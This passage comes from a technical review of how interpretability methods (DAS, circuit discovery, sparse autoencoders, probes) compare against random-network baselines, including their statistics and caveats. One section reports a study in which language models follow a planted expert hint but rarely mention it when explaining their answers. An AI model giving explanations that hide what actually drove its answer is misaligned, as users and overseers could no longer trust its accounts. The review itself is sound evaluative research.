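| h₂, which holds c | 34 | 0.53 |

Swapping a useless unit scores 0.81 because in 52 of the 64 pairs the right answer is the original output. An IIA of 0.8 can therefore be impressive or worthless, depending on how often the swaps should change the output. RAVEL, the editing test on which some partly random SAEs scored about as well as trained ones, uses the same general kind of swap.

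### Alignment maps

A network needn't keep m in a neuron of its own. If one neuron held h₁ + h₂ and another held h₁ − h₂, swapping either would move a bit of m and a bit of c together. An alignment map φ deals with this. It is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The swap then has three steps:

1. Apply φ to the base activation and the source activation.
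2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result and let the network carry on from there.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find φ. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps that weren't in the training data. DAS still intervenes on the network, but it has a trained part, as a probe does, and the training optimizes that part to produce the answers the researcher hopes to see.

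How much the trained part can do depends on the kind of map. The identity map, φ(h) = h, swaps neurons as they are. A linear map, in DAS an orthogonal matrix, rotates or reflects the activations first. With a linear map, the activation after the swap is

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace. Once the subspace is fixed, so is the result of every swap, and the network's later layers have to turn it into the right answer. A non-linear map has no such constraint.

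### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if φ can be any invertible function. Their theorem covers every algorithm that solves a task and every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs give the same activation at any layer.
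3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the later layers produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some φ gives a perfect match for every swap of values that actual inputs can produce. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second condition, if one ignores rounding.

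The Boolean task shows how the proof works. Take any network with a layer that has two numbers and a different activation for each of the eight inputs. Number the inputs from 1 to 8 and let φ map the activation for input k to (k, k), so that either coordinate identifies the input. Suppose the base is input 1, which is (0, 0, 0), and the source is input 7, which is (1, 1, 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (7, 1). No input produces this combination, so whoever designs φ can choose which activation φ⁻¹ returns for it. The algorithm outputs 1 for this base and source, so the designer picks any activation that makes the later layers output 1.

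Doing the same for all 56 pairs of different inputs gives the correct result for every pair. The network contributes almost nothing to this, because φ⁻¹ is a lookup table that already contains the values of m and y, and the later layers only need to be able to produce both answers. The general proof extends this to an infinite list of inputs, which is possible because a continuous activation space can hold all the extra entries.

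The fifth condition has little effect on the score in this example. It matters only when base and source are the same input, because then the swap changes nothing and the network has to get the answer right by itself. That happens in 8 of the 64 pairs, so a network that got every input wrong would still score 56/64, or 0.875. With 1,000 inputs it would score 0.999. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, but its construction suggests that failing need not lower their score much.

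### Untrained networks that pass

Even if such a map exists, gradient descent may not find it, and it may not work on new examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained and compared identity, linear and non-linear maps. Their non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, which are neural networks whose layers can run backwards.

Their main task is to decide, given four short vectors, whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons to over 99% accuracy, then tested algorithms that differ in their intermediate steps. One computes both equalities first, and another computes only the left one. Each equality held in half of the examples, so a swap with no effect would score about 0.5.

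The identity map generally did worst. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. With linear maps, IIA for both algorithms was clearly lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as Geiger and colleagues had found. From the linear results alone, a researcher might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and then discards them or makes them hard to reach. On untrained versions of the network, the most complex map reached an IIA above 0.8 in the first layer, and simpler maps gradually caught up during training.

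All three maps failed on one algorithm, which copies x₁ in its first step and does the rest of the computation in its second. Its IIA stayed near 0.5, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The maps probably weren't powerful enough. When the researchers trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of them right, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it never got more than 55% right, even on the training data. The practical danger is therefore smaller than the theorem suggests, though it grows with the size of the map.

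A second task gives the clearest evidence that non-linear maps can fail to distinguish between algorithms, because we know which algorithm each network was trained to use. Let p, q and r be three equalities between pairs of vectors. The expressions (p AND q) OR (q AND r) and q AND (p OR r) always have the same value but different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the two steps of the first expression in particular neurons of its second layer, and another to hold those of the second. With identity and linear maps, the first network had a near-perfect IIA for the algorithm it was trained on and only about 0.75 for the other, while the wrong algorithm scored about 0.65 on the second network. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks, and untrained networks often scored above 0.8.

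### The same test on language models

The language-model experiments used the name-completion task from Makelov and colleagues' work on SAEs, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

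Only the two larger models had learned the task by the end of training, but non-linear maps gave perfect IIA on untrained models of all four sizes. For the two smallest models, IIA was slightly lower after full training than before it, perhaps because training had made their activations point in similar directions, which makes the inputs harder for a map to separate.

Pythia-410M began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA from step 0, so someone using it would have found the algorithm thousands of steps before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map's IIA rose roughly with the model's accuracy and approached 1 only in the fully trained model.

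These results came from new sentences, so the maps hadn't just memorised the training sentences, but the same names appeared in training and testing. When the researchers tested on different names, even a non-linear map failed on the untrained Pythia-410M. On the trained model, the non-linear map stayed perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model therefore seems to have learned what to do with particular names, somewhat like the lookup table in the proof.

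The main pattern held in most of the five separately trained copies of Pythia-410M. One copy never learned the task. For another, the researchers found no alignment with any map, and they suspect they hadn't tuned the map's training well enough.

### What justifies a restricted map?

One reply is to restrict the map so that the test can fail. Most DAS studies already use linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply, and on Pythia-410M the linear map did poorly until the model could do the task.

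The usual justification for using a linear map is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store features in linear subspaces. If that is right, a linear map can find real features but isn't flexible enough to fit ones that aren't there. But the test then relies on the hypothesis, so a high IIA can't also be independent evidence for it. The evidence for the hypothesis is also mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. They also cite models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this is a weaker counterexample because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can swap the whole plane.

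Linear maps can also produce false positives. Earlier DAS studies sometimes found above-chance results on random models. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn some of the task.

Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older dispute about how powerful a probe should be, and don't claim to have solved it. They are inclined to trust the linear map because its score followed the model's progress, but say they can't support this intuition with an argument. They advise deciding case by case.

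The experiments support a more practical rule, which doesn't require knowing how networks store features. A researcher can make the map as flexible as they like, as long as it works on names or objects it hasn't seen and the same kind of map, with the same amount of training, fails on untrained networks. By that rule, the eight-layer map on Pythia-410M was too flexible for a test that reused names. It might be acceptable with new names, where a non-linear map distinguished the trained and untrained models.

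### Many circuits for one behaviour

Restricting the map doesn't make the explanation unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tied each variable to neurons without a trained map, and chose networks small enough to check every possibility.

They studied two ways of explaining a network. One is to look for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. The other is to start with an algorithm and use IIA to look for neurons that could hold its variables.

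Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. Starting from just two candidate algorithms, they also found 159 ways of assigning the algorithms' variables to neurons that gave an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

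One circuit can be interpreted in many ways because a neuron's activation is a continuous number, and the researcher has to choose the boundary between values that count as 0 and values that count as 1. In another XOR network, one first-layer neuron counts as NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) if the boundary is −0.003, and as NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0) if it is 0.321. The choice also changes what the neurons after it appear to compute.

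The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

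The totals exaggerate the disagreement. Some readings differ only in how a gate would treat a combination of inputs that never reaches it. In the second XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect placements, but two of these were

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

By De Morgan's laws, these are the same computation with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate values, and their placements use the same neurons. Some real conflict remains because, for example, either of two neurons could hold A OR B, and IIA provided no basis for choosing between them.

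Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since they can all work equally well for that. It matters more to someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one.

They also examined random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without any training, and again found more than one valid explanation, though they give no counts. Unlike the untrained Pythia models, these networks do compute the function, so an explanation of how they do it isn't a false positive. The result shows that training isn't what produces the multiple explanations, and that finding a valid circuit is no evidence that training built one.

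Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model, so it is uncertain whether large models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its narrow final layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

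A full search is impossible in language models, but researchers can still test whether a published circuit is better than an arbitrary one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared published circuits with random ones from the same trained model. This works like the Monte Carlo test, except that the random draws are sets of connections instead of networks.

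Here a circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs. To run it alone, the researcher replaces the activations flowing along all other connections with those from an altered input. In the "greater-than" task, for example, the model reads that a war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19.. and has to continue with a number above 73. The altered input changes 1973 to 1901, which keeps the sentence's form but removes the constraint.

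Shi and colleagues first set three strict tests, each of which assumes that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against it:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often, with a tolerance of ten percentage points either side of half.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
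- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from code, so the right circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
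|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings (naming the next variable) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, so the tests don't automatically reject correct circuits. But the tests may also pass faulty circuits, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often they do. The failures are more informative. The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about a fifth of the name-completion circuit's with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

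Two looser tests use the random circuits. For "sufficiency", the researchers built 100 random circuits, adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a set size. They tested whether the published circuit matched the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the 5% significance level, a published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the model's connections. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90%.

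That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because a random circuit with 90% of the connections can still fail to reproduce the behaviour if it lacks a single essential one. The result is good evidence that the published circuits contain the essential parts, but it doesn't rule out a lot of unnecessary material, which the minimality test found.

The other test, "partial necessity", checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four hand-found circuits passed when the random circuit came from the rest of the model. When it could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed. Oddly, for the two GPT-2 circuits, removing only the published circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the activations with zeros instead of values from an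 altered input, so the measured damage depends partly on what replaces the removed part.

All these random circuits keep the trained weights, so beating them shows only that the researchers chose better connections than chance would. It doesn't show how well the same search would do on an untrained network.

### Random directions for a single intervention

Many causal claims rest on a single direction in the activations rather than a whole circuit. A researcher finds the direction, removes or changes the activation's component along it, and sees the output change. The natural control is to do the same with a random direction, but *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that the choice of random direction can determine the result.

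In the experiment, language models answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made the three main models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the hint.

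The method fits a direction v that captures the difference between two versions of the hint, then erases it from the activation h:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

A second version of the intervention sets the component along v to the value it has when the hint names another option. For both versions, the score measures the shift in the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation. A score of 1 means the shift is as large as the one from changing the hint itself.

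Two kinds of null direction go through the same procedure. The covariance-matched direction is a random draw from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. It tests whether any typical direction would have the same effect. The shuffled-label direction comes from rerunning the whole fitting method on the same activations after randomly reassigning the labels that record which option each hint named. It tests whether the method produces an effective direction even without the right labels.

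In the case with the largest effect, the fitted direction accounted for the hint with an R² of 0.95 and clearly beat the covariance-matched direction in all three repetitions. But the shuffled-label direction, a control many papers would omit, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed the study's requirement that this share be reliably below 50%.

The shuffled-label direction probably does so well because it combines the same measured differences between activations under different hints. Regardless of the labels, it tends to point where changing the hint moves the activations, while a covariance-matched direction usually doesn't. This makes it a strict control, perhaps too strict, because some of the hint's signal may remain after shuffling. Failing it shows that most of the effect doesn't depend on correct labels, but not that the explanation ignores the hint. Eftekharizadeh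 likewise concludes only that the evidence doesn't establish a causal role.

In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, erasing the direction made no measurable difference to the explanation. The information was easy to read at that point, with an R² of 0.94, but the erasure moved the prediction by 0.0000, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.003.

Swapping whole activations also needs a control. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage, the prediction moved by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the hint named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the hint had named.

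A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed all the criteria on one measure. That comparison was still uneven, because the real and null directions had the same length but changed the activations by different amounts. Noël's experiments on removing SAE latents had a similar problem.

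## Findings that random networks do not reproduce

Several measures separate trained networks from random ones much more clearly than auto-interpretability scores do. One of the simplest for an SAE is to retrain it and check whether the same latents reappear.

### Agreement between seeds

An SAE starts from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. The training text and its order were the same for all 96, so the SAEs differed only in their starting values.

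The researchers then measured how often each latent reappeared:

1. Choose one SAE and take the decoder direction of one of its latents.
2. In each of the other 95 SAEs, find the latent whose decoder direction is most similar. It counts as a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7.
3. Divide the number of SAEs with a match by 95.
4. Call the latent stable if the result is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

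Matches are very unlikely by chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random direction's best match among 16,384 others would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

On the trained GPT-2, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average, and about 52% of latents were stable while 10% were unstable. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and unstable ones dominated across a wide range of similarity thresholds. SAEs on the random network could still get high detection scores, so the instability would not have been apparent from those scores.

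Detection evaluates each latent separately, but many different sets of latents may reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the latents in each set may be easy to describe. Agreement between seeds measures whether training on the same activations tends to produce one of these sets rather than the others.

Stable latents also contribute more to reconstruction and next-token prediction in the trained network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less than half as often. Removing the unstable latents still had little effect on either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The two groups' descriptions also differed. Among latents with good detection scores, "substring" appeared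 in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

The random-network result is puzzling. Most latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks respond to a single token. A token's embedding is the same whichever seed the SAE starts from, so one would expect at least the latents for common tokens to reappear across seeds.

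The random network's latents may be unstable across seeds because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times as many as the SAE has latents. The SAE can't give every token its own latent, and it may group unrelated tokens differently with each seed. If so, a larger SAE might find stable latents in the random network too. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 65,536 latents on trained networks, but they report the comparison with a random network only for 16,384 latents.

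The share of stable latents also depends on the SAE. Basic ReLU SAEs with about the same number of active latents had 81% stable latents on the trained GPT-2, although they explained less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892). On the trained Pythia-160M, one set of large SAEs had more unstable latents (47%) than stable ones (32%). A low share therefore doesn't show that a network is random, and the comparison has to use the same kind and size of SAE on both networks.

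SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even when there is real structure to find. In a test with artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues spread 80 features over 32 dimensions and put 20 more in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it into different directions from run to run. Unstable latents in GPT-2 also occupied much the same subspace from one seed to the next.

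SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on trained and random networks without learning the same latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs on trained language models with SAEs on versions that had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. Two measures of whether the latents had similar relations to one another, computed on 40,000 tokens, were both very low. The paper suggests that the little similarity it found may come from single-token latents.

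### Concepts in single dimensions

*The Signs Were Always There* looks for concepts without training an SAE. Its researchers gave a language model each token in its vocabulary by itself and recorded whether each coordinate of the residual stream was positive or negative. They then tested 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, each defined by a list of 50 words.

For a given coordinate, let p be the share of the concept's words for which it is positive, and q the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. The coordinate's score is

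(1 + |p − q|) / 2

Suppose a coordinate is positive for 45 of the 50 animal words and for 40% of other tokens. Then p is 0.9, q is 0.4, and the score is 0.75. This is the lowest score at which the paper counts a concept as discoverable.

The researchers ran the same search on one randomly initialised version of each of three models.

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Concepts discoverable in the random network |
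|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

(The paper's main experiment gives higher scores for the trained models, such as 0.874 for Qwen, so the settings apparently differed.)

The chance score here is above 0.5 because the search keeps the best of thousands of coordinates. For random sets of 50 tokens in the trained Qwen, the best coordinate scored 0.646 or less in 95% of cases. The random Qwen's 0.608 is therefore about what one would expect from unrelated words.

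Mistral's 11 concepts may also be due to chance. Its vocabulary is much smaller than the other two models', so some concepts may have had few whole-word tokens to test. If a concept has only 11 words, a random coordinate has the same sign for all of them with probability 1/1,024, so about four of Mistral's 4,096 coordinates would do so, and each would score about 0.75. The paper instead attributes the random networks' remaining scores to similarities between embeddings, but random embeddings have no similarities that reflect meaning.

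That fact also gives a mundane explanation for the main result. In an untrained network, "dog" and "horse" are as unrelated as "dog" and "seventeen", so a coordinate can group the animals only by luck. A trained embedding table already groups them. When the researchers searched only the embedding tables of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma, all 175 concepts were discoverable. The comparison with random networks is good evidence that training organised the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the layers contributed anything. Testing that would require a network with trained embeddings and random layers.

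The claim that individual coordinates are special needs a different baseline again, a random rotation of the trained activations.

### Board positions

Some concepts in board games cannot be determined from any single token. A chess move such as "Nf3" puts a knight on the square f3, but whether the knight is still there ten moves later depends on the moves in between.

Before the dispute over SAEs on random transformers began, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) compared SAE latents with the true state of a game board in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They studied two small eight-layer transformers, one trained on records of chess games and the other on records of Othello games. Both models received only the moves, from which the researchers could work out the true board. They trained the SAEs on the activations after the sixth layer.

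For chess, they defined 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. They then used two scores, both based on F1, which combines precision (how often a latent is right when it is active) with recall (how many of the true cases it catches):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the F1 of the best latent for each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction is stricter. It uses 1,000 games to find latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property, then measures the F1 of board predictions made from those latents alone in 1,000 other games.

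| Game and score | SAE on random network | SAE on trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random network's chess coverage is close to what a useless latent would get. A latent that was always active would have an average F1 of at most 0.08, since at most 32 of the 768 properties hold at any time. The gap in reconstruction is even larger, but the strict precision cutoff exaggerates it, because a latent with a precision of 0.94 contributes nothing.

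These scores measure whether an SAE captures particular facts that matter in the game, whereas fuzzing rewards any pattern that a language model can describe. Karvonen and colleagues also found many latents in the trained networks that followed surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens. These latents could have scored well on fuzzing but would add little to a reconstruction of the board.

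The comparison has no linear probe on the random network, so it doesn't show whether the random activations lack the information or the SAE fails to isolate it. The second is possible, since it happened in SAEBench's probing test on the untrained Pythia-1B.

### Networks that solve physics equations

The most careful null models in this group come from a study of physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. Such a network receives a position x and a time t and outputs a quantity u, such as the velocity of a fluid. Training penalises it when u fails to satisfy the equation. One example is Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in one dimension:

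uₜ + u·uₓ = ν·uₓₓ

The subscripts stand for rates of change in time and along x. The advection term, u·uₓ, describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, and the diffusion term, ν·uₓₓ, describes how friction smooths that motion out.

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R and Honnavar (2026) trained three networks on each of 12 equations. They fitted probes and SAEs to the hidden layers and compared the results with physical quantities such as the steepness of the solution. They calculated those quantities from independent solutions because a network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer and would correlate with that layer whatever the network had learned.

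Patil and colleagues found that shuffling a quantity's values among the grid points was too easy a test of its correlation with the network's hidden units. Every quantity passed by more than five standard deviations. The hidden units and most of the physical quantities are smooth functions of x and t, and two smooth functions often resemble each other by accident. For example, a unit that rises over time will correlate with any quantity that rises or falls over time. Shuffling turns the quantity into noise, so a stronger correlation before shuffling than after shows only that the quantity is smooth.

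The researchers therefore used whole networks as nulls. For the first six equations, each comparison included five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations. They gave every null network its own SAE and probes, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null scores. The networks trained on other equations are particularly useful because they had the same kind of training, so a score above theirs is harder to attribute to general effects of training such as larger weights.

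Of 25 quantities, 13 passed this test with the best single SAE latent and 16 with a linear probe. If the networks had learned nothing specific to their equations, one would expect only one or two to pass.

The table gives the R² of linear probes on the last hidden layer.

| Equation and quantity | Network trained on this equation | 95th percentile of nulls |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, steepness of the solution | 0.996 | 0.998 |
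| Burgers, steepness of the solution | 0.850 | 0.425 |
| Burgers, advection term | 0.450 | 0.074 |
| Burgers, diffusion term | 0.657 | 0.072 |

The heat network learned to solve its equation, with an error of 0.1%, even though it did not beat the null networks. Its solution is a smooth bump that any network of this kind can represent, so a trained network cannot do better. Burgers' equation produces a sharp shock, which there is no reason to expect the null networks to represent.

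The networks failed to solve two of the six equations, and these cases show that passing the test doesn't prove learning either. For one of them, which describes a wave moving at speed 30, the networks' solutions had an error of 98%, yet their SAE latents beat the nulls on all four quantities. The best match was a latent that seemed to follow the moving coordinate x − 30t. Because x only runs from −1 to 1, this coordinate depends almost entirely on time. Once the researchers removed the effect of time, the correlation was −0.04. Without the two failed equations, SAE latents pass the test on 8 of 16 quantities and probes on 13 of 16.

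Patil and colleagues then wrote down five predictions and tested them on three new equations, with 23 null networks for each. This time a probe had to beat the 95th percentile of the nulls by at least 0.05. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual comparisons came out as predicted. For a version of Burgers' equation with a different starting state, the probe for the diffusion term scored 0.991, compared with 0.149 for the nulls.

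The last layer contains the network's output, and a probe might work out an equation's terms from that, which would explain part of this result. To check, the researchers predicted each term from a cubic polynomial in x, t and the output. The polynomial reached an R² of between 0.81 and 0.96 for the advection terms, so the output explains much of the probes' success on those. For the diffusion terms it reached only 0.36, 0.58 and 0.70, while the probes reached about 0.99. That gap is large, though the comparison isn't quite even because the polynomial had 20 terms and the probe had 128 inputs.

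These networks would have failed the test of agreement between seeds. When the researchers matched decoder directions from different SAEs on the same network, the average cosine similarity was about 0.27, hardly above the 0.255 for two random sets of directions. But each latent had a counterpart in the other SAEs that was active at similar points, with an average correlation of 0.81 to 0.86. The SAEs had 512 latents for activations with only about three to five effective dimensions, so very different directions could produce nearly the same activity. Matching latents by direction, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, can therefore miss agreement that matching by activity would find.

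### Sparse computations

The tests so far concern what a network represents at one layer. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied how one set of latents produces the next. Three of the four had also worked on Heap and colleagues' study, and they wanted a measure that random networks would not match.

They trained two SAEs at once, one on the input to an MLP and one on its output. Any input latent can then affect any output latent by way of the MLP. The strength of this effect is

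Jᵢⱼ = change in output latent i per unit change in input latent j

The table of all these numbers is called the Jacobian. If raising an input latent by 0.1 raises an output latent by 0.05, the entry is 0.5. Each SAE had 32 active latents, so a token has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries that aren't zero. An ordinary pair of SAEs has no reason to keep most of them small. Farnik and colleagues added a penalty, so that training minimises

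reconstruction error of both SAEs + (λ/k²) · Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

where k is 32 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, each output latent then depends on only a few input latents, which would make the MLP's calculation easier to follow.

An entry of the Jacobian describes only the effect of a tiny change, so the researchers tested larger changes. They lowered input latents by 1, compared with a typical value of 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the entry correctly predicted the size of the change in the output latent.

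To measure sparsity, they counted the share of entries whose size exceeded fixed thresholds such as 0.01. On layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the trained network had a smaller share of large entries than a re-initialised one. The difference was modest with ordinary SAEs and much larger with the penalty, because the penalty removed more of the large entries in the trained network. The penalty left fuzzing scores almost unchanged, so those scores are insensitive to how directly latents depend on one another.

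This measure is more sensitive to the scale of the weights than any other measure here. Suppose every entry is 0.012, above the threshold of 0.01. Halving the MLP's final matrix halves the output, and if the output SAE's directions stay the same, every entry falls to 0.006. No entry then exceeds the threshold, although the output latents depend on the same number of input latents. The penalty has a similar problem, since λ is fixed while the size of the reconstruction error depends on the size of the activations. If a trained and a random network have different scales, the strength of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error therefore differs between them.

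A better measure would be the largest entries' share of the total. If the largest 5% of entries account for 60% of the total, they still do after every entry is halved.

The other measures are less sensitive to the scale of the activations. Cosine similarities and signs don't change when all the activations double. The board-game scores use a threshold for each latent that is a fraction of its maximum activation, and Patil and colleagues rescaled every hidden unit to the same variance before fitting anything. Scale could still have indirect effects, for example by changing how much each layer adds to the residual stream.

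*InterPLM* (2024) uses a stricter baseline in its SAE study of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. It randomizes the smallest ESM-2 by shuffling the values within each weight matrix and bias, much as Bricken and colleagues did with their one-layer transformer. It then follows the same procedure as for the trained network, trying six SAE settings for each layer and choosing among the results by how well the latents match biological concepts.

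Repeating the search for good settings matters because SAEs are sensitive to them. If researchers reuse settings tuned on the trained network, the random network may score badly only because those settings don't suit it. For Jacobians, shuffling can't fully control for scale, because the same values in a different arrangement can amplify typical activations more or less than before.

### What the measures have in common

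Explained variance and fuzzing depend only on the activations, the SAE and the text, and an SAE can do well on both by assigning latents to tokens. The measures that separate trained from random networks also use other information: a second SAE, a known board, a solved equation, a list of related words, or the calculation that connects two layers. A latent that responds only to "vegetables" gives no information about a chessboard, and it can't group "dog" with "horse". Token entropy is an exception, because it detects single-token latents directly.

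Most of these studies share a weakness in their baselines. The random versions of GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral had random embeddings as well as random layers, so the gaps between trained and random networks reflect everything that training changed. The studies also seem to have used only one random network for each comparison. With one null network, the Monte Carlo test can't give a p-value below 0.5. Another draw of the weights would hardly close the gap in the chess reconstruction scores, 0.85 against 0.01. For smaller gaps, a few more random networks would be worthwhile.

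A large gap also doesn't show that the network uses what it has learned. Patil and colleagues tested this separately by removing latents from the networks' hidden layers. When they removed the latent that best matched a quantity, 48–49% of the change in the output fell within the 20% of the grid where that quantity was largest. For other latents with the same overall effect, the figure was 21–26%. But removing the matching latent didn't consistently do more damage to how well the output satisfied the equation. In the heat network, removing it from the fourth layer did about twice as much damage as removing a comparable latent. In a network for the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, removing comparable latents did about ten times as much damage as removing the matching ones.

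## What a match with a random network shows

The results on random networks suggest a simple sceptical argument:

1. Researchers offer a score as evidence that a trained network has a certain structure.
2. A random network scores as high.
3. The random network doesn't have the structure.
4. So the score is no evidence that the trained network has it.

This argument works against the right kind of claim, but any of its premises can be false. Even when it succeeds, it only removes one reason to think the structure is real. It gives no reason to think it isn't, so any other evidence still counts.

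### Testing the premises

Whether the argument applies depends on what the researchers claim. Suppose a latent in a trained network has a fuzzing score of 0.87, and a random network scores equally high. The argument applies if someone takes the 0.87 as evidence that the trained network learned a concept. It doesn't apply if the claim is only that a description predicts where the latent is active, because descriptions can fit a random network's latents too.

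The claim that a random network scores as high as a trained one needs evidence, and a non-significant difference isn't enough. Suppose 100 latents from a trained network average 0.87, 100 from a random one average 0.85, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.05, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a real advantage for the trained network. To show a match, researchers should choose beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that margin in either direction.

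Two networks can also match because the task is too easy, as the heat equation was for Patil and colleagues' probes.

The premise that the random network lacks the structure is true of some kinds of structure and false of others.

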